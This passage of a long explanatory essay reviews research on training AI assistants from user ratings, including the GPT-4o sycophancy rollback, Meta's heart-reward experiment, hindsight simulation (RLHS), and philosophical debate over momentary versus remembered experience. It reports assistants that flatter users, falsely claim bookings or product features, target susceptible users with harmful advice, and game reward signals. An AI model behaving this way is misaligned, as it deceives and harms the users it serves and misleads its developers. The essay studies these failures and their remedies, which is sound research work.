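The model behaved almost entirely safely at the start, except in some of the advice chats, but the harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, users couldn't see that the booking had failed, so they reasonably rated what was visible to them.

Because it is less realistic to assume that every user in the therapy setting would reward encouragement to take drugs, Williams and colleagues ran versions in which only some did, down to 2%. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful replies mainly to them. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would see almost nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also often showed little change.

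Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but had a side effect in the booking setting. The trained model's responses no longer contained false claims that the trip was booked, but they more often contained nudges against booking at all, which are harder to detect than false claims. One example was a question about whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.

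The researchers decided how the simulated users would rate harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would rate them that way. They also call the advice setting unrealistic. The results do show how training on such ratings changes a model, and that ratings from a small minority of users may be enough to change it. It is still unclear whether optimising over longer conversations would help or hurt. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models did not become noticeably more harmful.

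### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Some months later, a version of this problem appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, first by training it on examples of ideal responses and then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals covered whether a response was correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's written principles, and whether users liked it. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

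OpenAI believes the update weakened its main signal. Adding a new signal can do this without any fault in the old one. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, and a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The order flips as soon as the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, although neither signal has changed its score for either reply. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.)

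Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the model because users approved of it, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

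The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied partly on thumbs clicks, and a model that had learned to earn them was likely to do well. The expert testers gave OpenAI a different kind of evidence, which is probably why they noticed something that did not show up in the test results.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. As well as flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so a few days of such replies could have affected many people.

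OpenAI reports that each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but it gives no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. It also says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, was more sceptical. In comments quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. He thought this was the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on clicks. But *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes user signals such as thumbs clicks as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so the company may have used them in some other form before.

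OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing a model, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying its release even when A/B tests looked good, and to sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it was revising its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure this.

These were plans, so they don't show how OpenAI trains its models in 2026. Sharma and colleagues wrote that year that human feedback was still central to training assistants, but we can't tell from this how much weight any company gives to clicks.

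### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta has published much more detail about a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of Meta's AI assistant can add to a reply. Users give them to only about one reply in a thousand, often when a conversation ends warmly.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the assistant. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. These effects are modest. If half of users would normally stay, 8% higher odds would mean about 52% stay.

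The analysis accounted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but it can't show that replies which earn hearts make people come back. People who already like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to return. Returning is also evidence of decision utility (what people choose) rather than of how good the sessions were.

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts Meta had seen when it tested those versions on users.

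That result is impressive, but Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly to earn hearts, so it doesn't show that such training would avoid Goodhart's law. The reward model was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so the researchers expected it to improve mainly tone and style.

Meta trained three versions of a larger model. All three had rewards for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on hearts. It then assigned users at random to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

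| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 37% for its increase, and from about 1% to 19% for the moderate version's. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, but one user can send many prompts, and some users give hearts much more freely than others. The moderate version's gain may not be reliable.

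The live tests measured hearts, not whether users stayed. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the effect would be tiny. A rise in hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies is an increase of 0.028 percentage points, which corresponds to about 0.02% higher odds of staying if the first-day figures also count hearts per reply.

The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by about a sixth, although the paper's summary says that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Both new versions also broke safety rules slightly more often in tests, partly because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the data, but this helped only a little, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

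The trained versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warm tone may be part of what people want. But both versions also learned to say goodbye more often. In the original data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tended to give hearts as they left. The reward model learned this association, so training rewarded goodbyes. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in the middle of a conversation, and when one user kept typing gibberish, it replied with a series of goodbyes.

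A peak-end score would also reward a pleasant close like this. That doesn't show users were following the peak-end rule, because they gave hearts to individual replies, and many of those happened to come last. But Meta's assistant did learn to end conversations, so training on approval needn't make an assistant keep people talking. Training on total minutes would have taught it to prolong conversations.

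Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights and judged the moderate version a reasonable balance. They also suggest counting hearts only when a reply has a high helpfulness score. In their weighted sum, a large enough gain in predicted hearts can make up for an unhelpful reply, so an early "bye" can raise the total reward. Under the proposed rule, a goodbye would earn the reward only where it made sense. They have not tested this rule, and it would work only as well as the helpfulness model, which was trained on paid annotators' judgements of replies, not on the results of the advice.

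## Asking for feedback after the consequences are known

A developer can base ratings on the results of advice by waiting until the user knows how things turned out, or by showing a rater a prediction of the outcome. Liang and colleagues, whose shopping assistant appeared in the first section, use predictions in Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). They released a first version in January 2025 and published the paper in July 2026.

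### Three televisions

One of their simulated customers needs 8K resolution and wants the cheapest television that has it. The assistant can see the details below, but the customer has to ask for them.

| Option | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

An assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice, so the customer bought it. An assistant trained with RLHS recommended C, which was the right choice given the available information.

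Liang and colleagues score each decision by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something without the required feature scores −1. If the purchase has the feature, its score is the lowest price of any option that has it divided by the price the customer paid. C therefore scores 1, A scores about 0.77 (1,438 / 1,860), and B scores −1 if it lacks 8K.

### Why an assistant can inflate a forecast

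A customer rating the chat straight away has to guess how good her purchase will be. To describe that guess, Liang and colleagues start from the utility she gets from what she does after the chat:

U = Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t; θ).

The sum runs from the end of the chat over the next N steps. At each step, s_t is the state of the world, a_t is her action, and r is how good the result is for her, given her preferences θ. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

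At the end of the chat she doesn't know the state of the world, such as whether B has 8K. She has a belief about it, b, which the chat has helped to form. A world model, a system that predicts what happens after an action, has its own estimate, P_W. The two values differ in which of these they use:

foresight value = E[U], with the state drawn from b

hindsight value = E[U], with the state drawn from P_W.

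E[U] is the expected utility, the average utility over the possible states. Suppose the customer ends the chat 90% sure that B has 8K, while the world model's estimate is 30%. If B is worth 1 with 8K and −1 without it, buying B has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a hindsight value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The assistant can raise the foresight value by praising B more confidently, but it can't raise the hindsight value as long as the chat is never an input to the world model. If the world model is a language model, the developer can leave the chat out of its prompt.

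The assistant still influences the rating through the customer's decision. This is intended, because steering her towards C improves both the outcome and the rating.

Liang and colleagues argue that training on a world model's predictions works even if the model makes mistakes, since the assistant has no incentive to distort those predictions. That is true of what the assistant says, but it can still gain by choosing advice that the world model overrates. If the world model overrates televisions with unspecified features, for example, the assistant can learn to recommend them. Harder training would then lead the assistant to exploit the world model's errors, much as it leads an assistant to exploit a user's errors.

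The assistant can also please the rater in ways unrelated to the outcome. Liang and colleagues note on their project page that an assistant can raise its reward by manipulating the rater's emotions as well as her beliefs. Showing her the outcome corrects a false belief about the television, but she may still rate a charming assistant higher than a blunt one that gave the same advice.

### How far ahead the rater has to see

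Some consequences arrive after the rater has given her verdict. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. If r always lies between r_min and r_max, then comparing two assistants by the first N steps of consequences, instead of by all of them, changes the difference in their utility by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

They then assume that raters choose between two experiences as in the Bradley-Terry model, where a larger difference in utility makes a rater more likely to choose the better one. For large enough N, the probability that a rater prefers one experience is then arbitrarily close to what it would be if she knew every consequence.

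The limit depends on γ as well as N. With r between −1 and 1 and γ at 0.9, the limit is 18 when N is 0, about 6.3 after 10 steps and about 0.09 after 50. With γ at 0.99, the limit takes roughly 760 steps to fall below 0.1. The result is therefore much less useful for decisions such as choosing a career or a pension, where late consequences count nearly as much as early ones.

The proof covers the error from stopping early, but not the error from a world model that predicts badly. In the first version, Liang and colleagues also explicitly assume that a person can accurately estimate all the rewards she has received so far, which isn't true of a rater who follows the peak-end rule. They treat her preferences as constant too, although a rater's standards can change.

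### From conversation to training

In the experiments, a language model (Llama-3.1-70B) played the customer, which made it possible to produce thousands of ratings. Each one took five steps:

1. The customer asks the assistants of two different shops about the same kind of product.
2. She reasons about what she has heard and chooses A, B, C or no purchase.
3. She learns how the decision turned out.
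4. She says which shop's service she found more satisfactory.
5. The researchers use many such comparisons to train the assistant.

The version trained on immediate feedback leaves out the third step, so the customer judges the service on the conversation alone.

The researchers tried two amounts of information in that step. With partial hindsight, the customer gets limited information, such as whether the item she bought has the feature she needed. With oracle hindsight, she gets full information, including what she would have got from the other options. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, since people rarely learn how the televisions they didn't buy would have turned out.

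It can also allow bad advice whose harm the outcome doesn't reveal. In one failure the paper reports, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but an assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and got the racks, so she couldn't tell from the outcome that she had overpaid by $180. Similarly, if an assistant wrongly talks someone out of buying anything, she never sees what she missed.

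Simulation has an advantage over real outcomes when luck is involved. Suppose sound advice works out 80% of the time and poor advice 40% of the time. If a rater sees one outcome of each, the sound advice does better in 48% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.6), the poor advice does better in 8%, and the rest are ties. A developer can simulate the same decision many times and average the results, but a real user sees only one outcome. The television example doesn't test this, because luck doesn't affect whether a set has 8K.

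### Results with simulated customers

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each kind of advice, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the trained models on 1,200 further cases.

The experiments used two training methods. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) follows the usual RLHF procedure, in which a reward model scores the assistant's new replies. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The table gives the first version's results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task. Ratings and utility are both on a scale from −1 to 1.

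| Feedback used in training | Rating (DPO) | True utility (DPO) | Rating (PPO) | True utility (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Customers of the assistants trained on immediate feedback were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have done better to buy nothing. PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new replies that score well on the reward model. Most of the improvement came from partial hindsight, and telling customers about the other options added little. The best possible average score is below 1 because in some cases no option meets the requirement and the right decision scores 0.

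The researchers also tested Llama-3-8B on advice about restaurants and online courses. Each case again had three options, with a price and eight features such as the wine list or career support. As before, immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while RLHS raised true utility.

RLHS also worked with a weaker world model. When the assistant's own small model predicted the outcomes, true utility under PPO was 0.12, compared with 0.18 using the 70B model, but still far above −0.71. However, the outcomes were easy to predict, since each product had only a short list of features.

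A developer who reuses a trained assistant as the world model should recheck its predictions. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a language model that accurately estimated the chance that a push would end in a hazard. Training this model on comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability to outcomes that never happen in that situation, so it withheld safe pushes. Training on observed outcomes moved at most 1.4 points. Liang and colleagues used comparisons to train the assistant, not the world model, so their results don't have this problem.

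The benefits seem to extend beyond shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 accuracy on questions about hallucination (made-up claims). After training on shopping conversations, accuracy was 0.43 with immediate feedback and 0.50 with RLHS. Sycophancy scores, where lower is better, hardly changed. They were 0.685 before training, 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after RLHS. The researchers give no margins of error for any of these scores, so the small differences may be due to chance.

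### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. They had trained both with DPO, one on immediate feedback (the RLHF model) and the other on partial hindsight (the RLHS model). Each participant did one of ten shopping tasks with one of the assistants, so ten people tried each assistant on each task.

The researchers gave participants a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants could ask about that feature or the price, then chose whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used these decisions to calculate the regret rate.

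| Model | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| RLHS | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either model. Once buyers knew what they had bought, the RLHF model's rating fell by more than a point, while the RLHS model's stayed the same. Users of the RLHS model also gave higher immediate ratings when their true utility was higher. The RLHF model's immediate ratings had no significant relationship with true utility, so they were little help in identifying which users it had advised well.

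This is direct evidence that learning about an outcome can change how people rate a chat, because the second rating came soon after the first and little else had changed. The differences were also highly significant. But the researchers generated the assistants' replies in advance, so the study covers the models' behaviour in only ten tasks, no matter how many people read the replies. In those tasks, the rate of false claims was 80% for the RLHF model and 0% for the RLHS model. The gap may be smaller for better models, which may make fewer false claims to begin with.

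People who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so the average drop understates how much disappointed buyers' ratings fell.

### What the experiments leave untested

Neither model was trained on ratings from real people. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against real people in a separate study, where 30 people judged each of ten scenarios. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten and made the same purchasing decisions 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten. Majority votes also hide disagreement between individuals, which matters if users want different things from an assistant.

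The outcomes were unusually easy to check. Half the participants finished the study in under five minutes, and a single fact determined whether the purchase was good. No single fact can show whether advice about leaving a partner was good, and the effects of that advice depend on many later decisions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complex processes with several stages, and that people with different preferences may value the same outcome differently.

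*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025), a proof of concept by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, projects how a model's advice might spread through society over time and uses the projections to refine the model's reward. The team also wrote 100 scenarios in which a harmless-looking request could indirectly cause harm. Across several safety tests, their method won an average of more than 70% of comparisons with the strongest alternative. These results show that a model can learn to take predicted harms into account, but not that the predictions are right, which is much harder to check for a whole society than for the purchase of a television.

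RLHS addresses only one of the causes listed in the section on why the two ratings differ, which is new information. Participants had no time to forget the chat, and the researchers had told them what to want. The woman who decided she would rather spend her evenings differently has no hidden fact to learn, so a simulated outcome would not settle which of her ratings to use.

In a 2024 workshop abstract, Liang and colleagues describe the benefit as hindsight gained by "simply delaying human feedback". Delaying feedback provides hindsight only if the user learns the consequences in the meantime, and their theory assumes the user does.

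### Asking real users later

Real delayed ratings avoid the need for a world model, but most users won't give them. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that sends people news recommendations. The POPROX team wanted surveys because clicks provide no information about subscribers who never click. They kept the weekly surveys as short as they could and had to build their own system for rotating the questions, but very few people engaged with the surveys. They also found almost no published research on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect users, or how long the effect lasts, so they had little evidence for deciding when to ask.

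Users rarely give even one-click ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat assistant for programmers, users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. If one in ten of those users also answered a later survey, 100,000 conversations would yield 2,000 immediate ratings but only 200 pairs of immediate and later ratings from the same person.

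Delay also slows learning. A developer who waits a month for each round of ratings can complete at most twelve consecutive rounds a year, and the ratings may be for a version of the assistant that is no longer in use. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within a week, so a survey a month later would have come too late to protect users.

A delayed survey also raises privacy problems. The developer has to keep a link between a person and her chat until she answers. To find out whether she knows the outcome, the developer must ask what happened, which may mean asking about an illness, a debt or a divorce, and her answer may include details about people who never used the assistant. If the developer deleted the chat and kept only the score, it could still compare two versions of an assistant, but it couldn't train a reward model, which requires both the replies and their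 scores.

Liang and colleagues chose simulation partly because exposing people to real consequences is ethically difficult. This objection is strong when a developer deliberately tries out risky advice, but weaker when an assistant is already in use, because its users live with the consequences whether or not anyone asks about them.

### Which reply earned the rating?

A user may read hundreds of replies in a month and then give one score for all of them. To train on that score, the developer has to work out which replies raised or lowered it.

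Crediting the reply that helped is difficult even when users give feedback during the chat. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chat models already in public use, found that users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the assistant's earlier question that led to it. Models trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. They also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. Because of these and other biases, the developers used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies, not as a direct reward.

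With a monthly survey, the effect of a single reply is usually too small to see. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, when individual ratings have a standard deviation σ:

n ≈ 16 σ² / d².

Suppose monthly ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a new version of the assistant changes every reply and raises the rating by 0.5, about 256 people per group are enough to detect the increase. If changing a single reply raises it by 0.05, the test needs about 25,600 per group. Delayed ratings are therefore much better suited to comparing whole versions than to judging individual replies.

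*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) describes the same difficulty in recommender systems. Its model represents a user's overall satisfaction as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that changes slowly with the quality of what she consumes. "Chocolate" items get high engagement now but reduce engagement in the long run, while "Kale" items do the opposite. One piece of chocolate barely changes her satisfaction, so the system can easily detect its immediate appeal but can hardly detect its long-term harm.

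The user's next message gives feedback that is easier to attribute. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, and complains when the assistant doesn't comply. The method then shows the model her complaint and recalculates how likely each word of its original reply would have been. It treats the words that become less likely as the ones at fault. This hindsight comes from real people within seconds and can single out part of a reply. But it depends on the user noticing the problem during the chat, so it would miss an assistant's false claim to have booked a flight.

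### Predicting the later answer

A developer can also use early signals to estimate what people will say later. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and Lalmas, 2023) studied this approach for recommendations, where the target measure could take weeks to arrive. The paper used a Bayesian filter to combine early results with whatever full results were available. The filter updates its estimate as evidence comes in, giving more weight to more reliable evidence.

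Suppose past users rated an assistant 6 out of 10 after a month, with a variance of 4. A new user's behaviour on the first day points to a rating of 8, also with a variance of 4. The two are equally reliable, so the estimate moves to 7 and its variance halves to 2. In the second week her behaviour points to 5, with a variance of 2, so the estimate moves back to 6 and the variance falls to 1. The developer has a usable estimate after a day and a better one after two weeks, and can replace it with her real rating when it arrives. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the errors are independent.)

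A longer paper, *Impatient Bandits* (2025), reports that the method did significantly better than relying on short-term measures or waiting for delayed ones, in a test on a recommendation system with hundreds of millions of users. It also proves that the speed of learning depends on how much the early signals reveal about the later result. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system used at YouTube that turns predictions of short-term behaviour into recommendations chosen for long-term satisfaction. This kind of prediction is therefore practical at a large scale, at least for systems that choose among existing songs or videos.

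The early signals are easy to misread. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), a user searched for "Conference poster layout", spent 42.6 seconds on the AI-written summary and then searched for something more specific. One version of a model that predicts satisfaction treated the long viewing time as a sign that the summary was comprehensive, and the new search as a sign that it had missed what she needed. She had ticked "Too Verbose" but left "Not What I Wanted" unticked.

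Predicting later ratings from early signals is also riskier for an assistant than for a recommender, because an assistant writes its own replies and can learn to prompt those signals. Suppose users who write a long thank-you message tend to give high ratings a month later. An assistant trained to earn such messages might start asking for thanks, and the messages would then no longer predict later ratings. To detect this, the developer has to keep surveying a random sample of users a month later and compare their answers with the predictions, especially after each new round of training.

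## Arguments about which rating measures what matters

A developer who can predict what users will say next month still has to decide whether to aim for that answer. Better measurement won't settle this, because even perfect records of how an evening felt to a user and what the user thinks of it now can conflict. Some writers hold that how the experience felt at the time is what matters, some that the later judgement is, and some that both are only evidence about something else.

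### The argument for moments

The argument for counting moments has four premises:

1. People live an experience one moment at a time, so how good it was depends on how good its moments were.
2. If one part of an experience feels better and the rest feels the same, the whole is better.
3. One scale can compare how pleasant different moments are.
4. How pleasant the experience is matters for the decision at hand.

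If all four are true, the right measure is total experienced utility, and a retrospective rating is at best an estimate of it.

Kahneman and colleagues turn the argument into mathematics. They describe an experience by its utility profile, a record of how pleasant each moment is, with 0 as neutral. They then propose rules, or axioms, for the total utility of a profile:

- **Axiom 1:** Adding a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged.
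- **Axiom 2:** Making any moments more pleasant never lowers the total.
- **Axiom 3:** Swapping one part for a part with a higher total raises the total of the whole.
- **Axiom 4:** If two experiences improve by the same amount for the same length of time, their ranking stays the same.

Axioms 1 and 2 imply that adding discomfort can't make an experience better. By Axiom 1, adding 30 neutral seconds to the 60 seconds in cold water leaves the total unchanged. If those 30 seconds are mildly painful instead, the total can't be higher, because under Axiom 2 making moments less pleasant never raises it. The longer trial therefore can't be better than the short one, although most participants chose to repeat the longer one.

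The first three axioms, with a technical condition about continuity, hold exactly when a person ranks experiences by

U = ∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt.

Here v converts momentary ratings into values. It gives 0 the value 0 and never falls as the rating rises, but the axioms don't otherwise fix its shape, and the shape can change the ranking. Suppose a user rates one chat 3 throughout its ten minutes and another 9 throughout its two minutes. If v leaves ratings as they are, the first chat has the higher total, 30 to 18. If v squares them, the second does, 162 to 90.

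Axiom 4 removes this freedom by making the step from 2 to 3 worth as much as the step from 8 to 9. Axioms 1, 2 and 4 together therefore give the plain integral from the first section.

The mean and the peak-end score both break Axiom 1. Session A in the previous comparison of rewards had five minutes at 6. Adding a neutral sixth minute lowers its mean from 6 to 5 and its peak-end score from 6 to 3.

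### What the scale has to do

Adding up ratings requires a correctly placed zero, and a 6 must mean the same thing whenever the person gives it. Kahneman and colleagues think a true zero is realistic, and they compare pleasure to temperature. If someone keeps one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a warmer pail, eventually neither hand feels hot or cold. Different temperatures can produce the same neutral feeling, and Kahneman and colleagues think people recognise neutral moods in the same way.

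Keeping the scale constant is harder. Kahneman and colleagues concede that it probably doesn't stay constant across very different situations, such as someone's experiences as a baby and as an adult. Users who have adapted to an assistant may have a milder version of this problem if they now give an 8 only to something better than before.

There is some evidence that people share a scale for pain. An observer estimated the discomfort of 53 colonoscopy patients every minute, and the peak-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. A given estimate must therefore have meant roughly the same discomfort from one patient to the next. But boredom during a chat is usually harder to see than pain during a procedure.

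People can also be wrong about how they feel right now. The philosopher Daniel Haybron, in *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007), gives the example of a noisy refrigerator. Someone who lives with the whine may stop noticing it, then feel relief when it stops. If the noise had been bothering her all along, her momentary ratings were too high. People who think momentary experience is what matters can accept this without giving up their view, but they then have to treat momentary ratings as fallible evidence too.

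The rating of a moment also has to reflect all the effects that other events have on how it feels. Whether a strenuous afternoon walk appeals to someone depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. If she played tennis, a rating she gives during the walk already reflects her tired legs, so Kahneman and colleagues see no need to adjust it. But *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that experienced utility needs both measurements that capture every relevant aspect of a moment and episodes that are independent of the others around them, and that such episodes may be hard to find.

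### Does order matter?

If total utility is an integral over time, the order of the moments makes no difference, only how long the person spends at each level. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (2023), Mitrouchev considers both this neutrality about time and the separability in Axiom 3 philosophically doubtful.

The best-known case against both is in Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He imagines two lives with equal sums of momentary well-being, where every moment in one has an equally good counterpart in the other. One life goes from a deprived childhood to success and a peaceful retirement, while the other goes from early bliss to misery. He thinks most people would call the life that improves better.

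Velleman doesn't think this is because later years carry more weight. Suppose a politician knows only that his life will include ten successful years. He probably wouldn't care much whether they came in his thirties or his fifties. But he would care if he knew that the early success would lead to a sudden decline and the late success would complete a slow rise.

In Velleman's view, events get part of their value from their place in a story. When a politician wins an election after years of struggle, the win rewards that struggle. A lottery win could make him just as well off from day to day, but his struggle would have contributed nothing to it. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage can lay the foundation for a happy marriage to the same person, or they can be wasted years before a happy second marriage. A formula that uses only the amounts of well-being and their order gives such cases the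 same value.

The same can happen in an evening with an assistant. One user spends a frustrating hour on a broken program and finally understands the fault. Another spends an equally frustrating hour, gives up, and watches a comedy clip that she enjoys exactly as much as the first user enjoyed her discovery. Both give the same ratings in the moment, but the first user's evening seems to have gone better.

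Someone who defends judging by moments can reply that the discovery will make later moments better, for example when the first user fixes her next program herself. This is probably true in most real cases, but it doesn't answer Velleman, because his examples hold all the moments equal. Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, goes further and argues that narrative should count only when it affects experience. On his view, if the two users' experiences really are equal from start to finish, they are equally valuable.

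The dispute depends partly on why people prefer experiences that improve over time. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, finds this preference plausible and asks what best explains it. If people value the improvement for its own sake, a developer could make a session better by moving the dull part to the start, but this would not help if they value effort that pays off.

Velleman's objection is also weaker for short experiences in which little happens. He grants that a life with almost no narrative structure, such as one spent semiconscious and inactive, would be worth only the sum of its good and bad moments. A minute of cold water has almost as little structure, unlike a month of planning a shop.

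### Is pleasure what people want?

Someone can accept the whole calculation and still not want the highest total. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by applying their theory only where a separate value judgement has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion, which they don't think is the case for every human outcome. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) adds that a concept of momentary utility covering only pleasure and pain would not be adequate.

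But some people who seem to reject the total may have overlooked how long the bad parts lasted. Suppose an evening contains ten minutes of delight and fifty minutes of mild boredom, and the user would rate each minute of boredom at −1. The boredom adds up to −50, so the evening's total is positive only if the delight averages more than 5 per minute. Someone who neglects duration will call it a good evening without making that comparison. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who don't regret their addiction similarly remember the intense pleasure and give little weight to the much longer stretches of mild pain.

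Forgetting how long an experience lasted explains some disagreements between the two ratings but not others. A student can know how long an evening of studying statistics lasts and still prefer it to a more pleasant evening because they want to learn.

### The argument for looking back

The case for the retrospective rating has three premises:

1. The memory of an experience lasts much longer than the experience.
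2. People decide what to do next by what they remember.
3. Looking back, people can use information and values that they lacked or ignored at the time.

On this view, the later rating is the one that belongs to the person's continuing life, so it should win when the two disagree.

The memory of a one- or two-week holiday may last for decades. In a cover story by the Association for Psychological Science, psychologist Terence Mitchell's team suggests that people may go on holiday partly because they will enjoy anticipating and remembering the trip for longer than the trip itself.

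The enjoyment people get from remembering is a good reason to care about memories but a poor reason to prefer the retrospective rating. That enjoyment also happens at particular moments, so it can be included in the total of moment-by-moment enjoyment. Kahneman and colleagues do this when they treat a safari in Kenya and the later slide shows and storytelling as one extended outcome. A retrospective rating measures what someone now thinks of the safari, not how much pleasure she will get from thinking about it over the next twenty years.

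### The spring-break study

Earlier evidence that people choose by memory came mostly from short laboratory tasks. In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) tested the idea on real holidays lasting 4 to 11 days. They recruited 46 students and analysed data from 41.

About two weeks before leaving, and again a few days before, the students predicted how they would feel. During the trip, the handheld computer prompted them at seven random times a day, or about 56 times over an average trip. They rated five positive and five negative emotions from 0 to 6, and their agreement with three statements about enjoying the break from 1 to 5. They answered matching questions about the trip as a whole a few days after returning and again about four weeks after returning. A week later, the researchers asked whether they would take the same holiday again, knowing what they now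 knew, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Students expected and remembered more enjoyment and more negative emotion than they reported during the break. Wirtz and colleagues think people leave out the uneventful hours, so both the good and the bad parts seem more intense.

The students' predictions, their ratings during the trip and their memories of it all correlated with the wish to go again, the predictions most weakly and the memories most strongly. The researchers then used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates the separate contribution of each measure, and found that only the memories predicted the wish directly. The ratings from the trip mattered indirectly, because they strongly predicted the memories. When the two differed, the students' wishes followed what they remembered.

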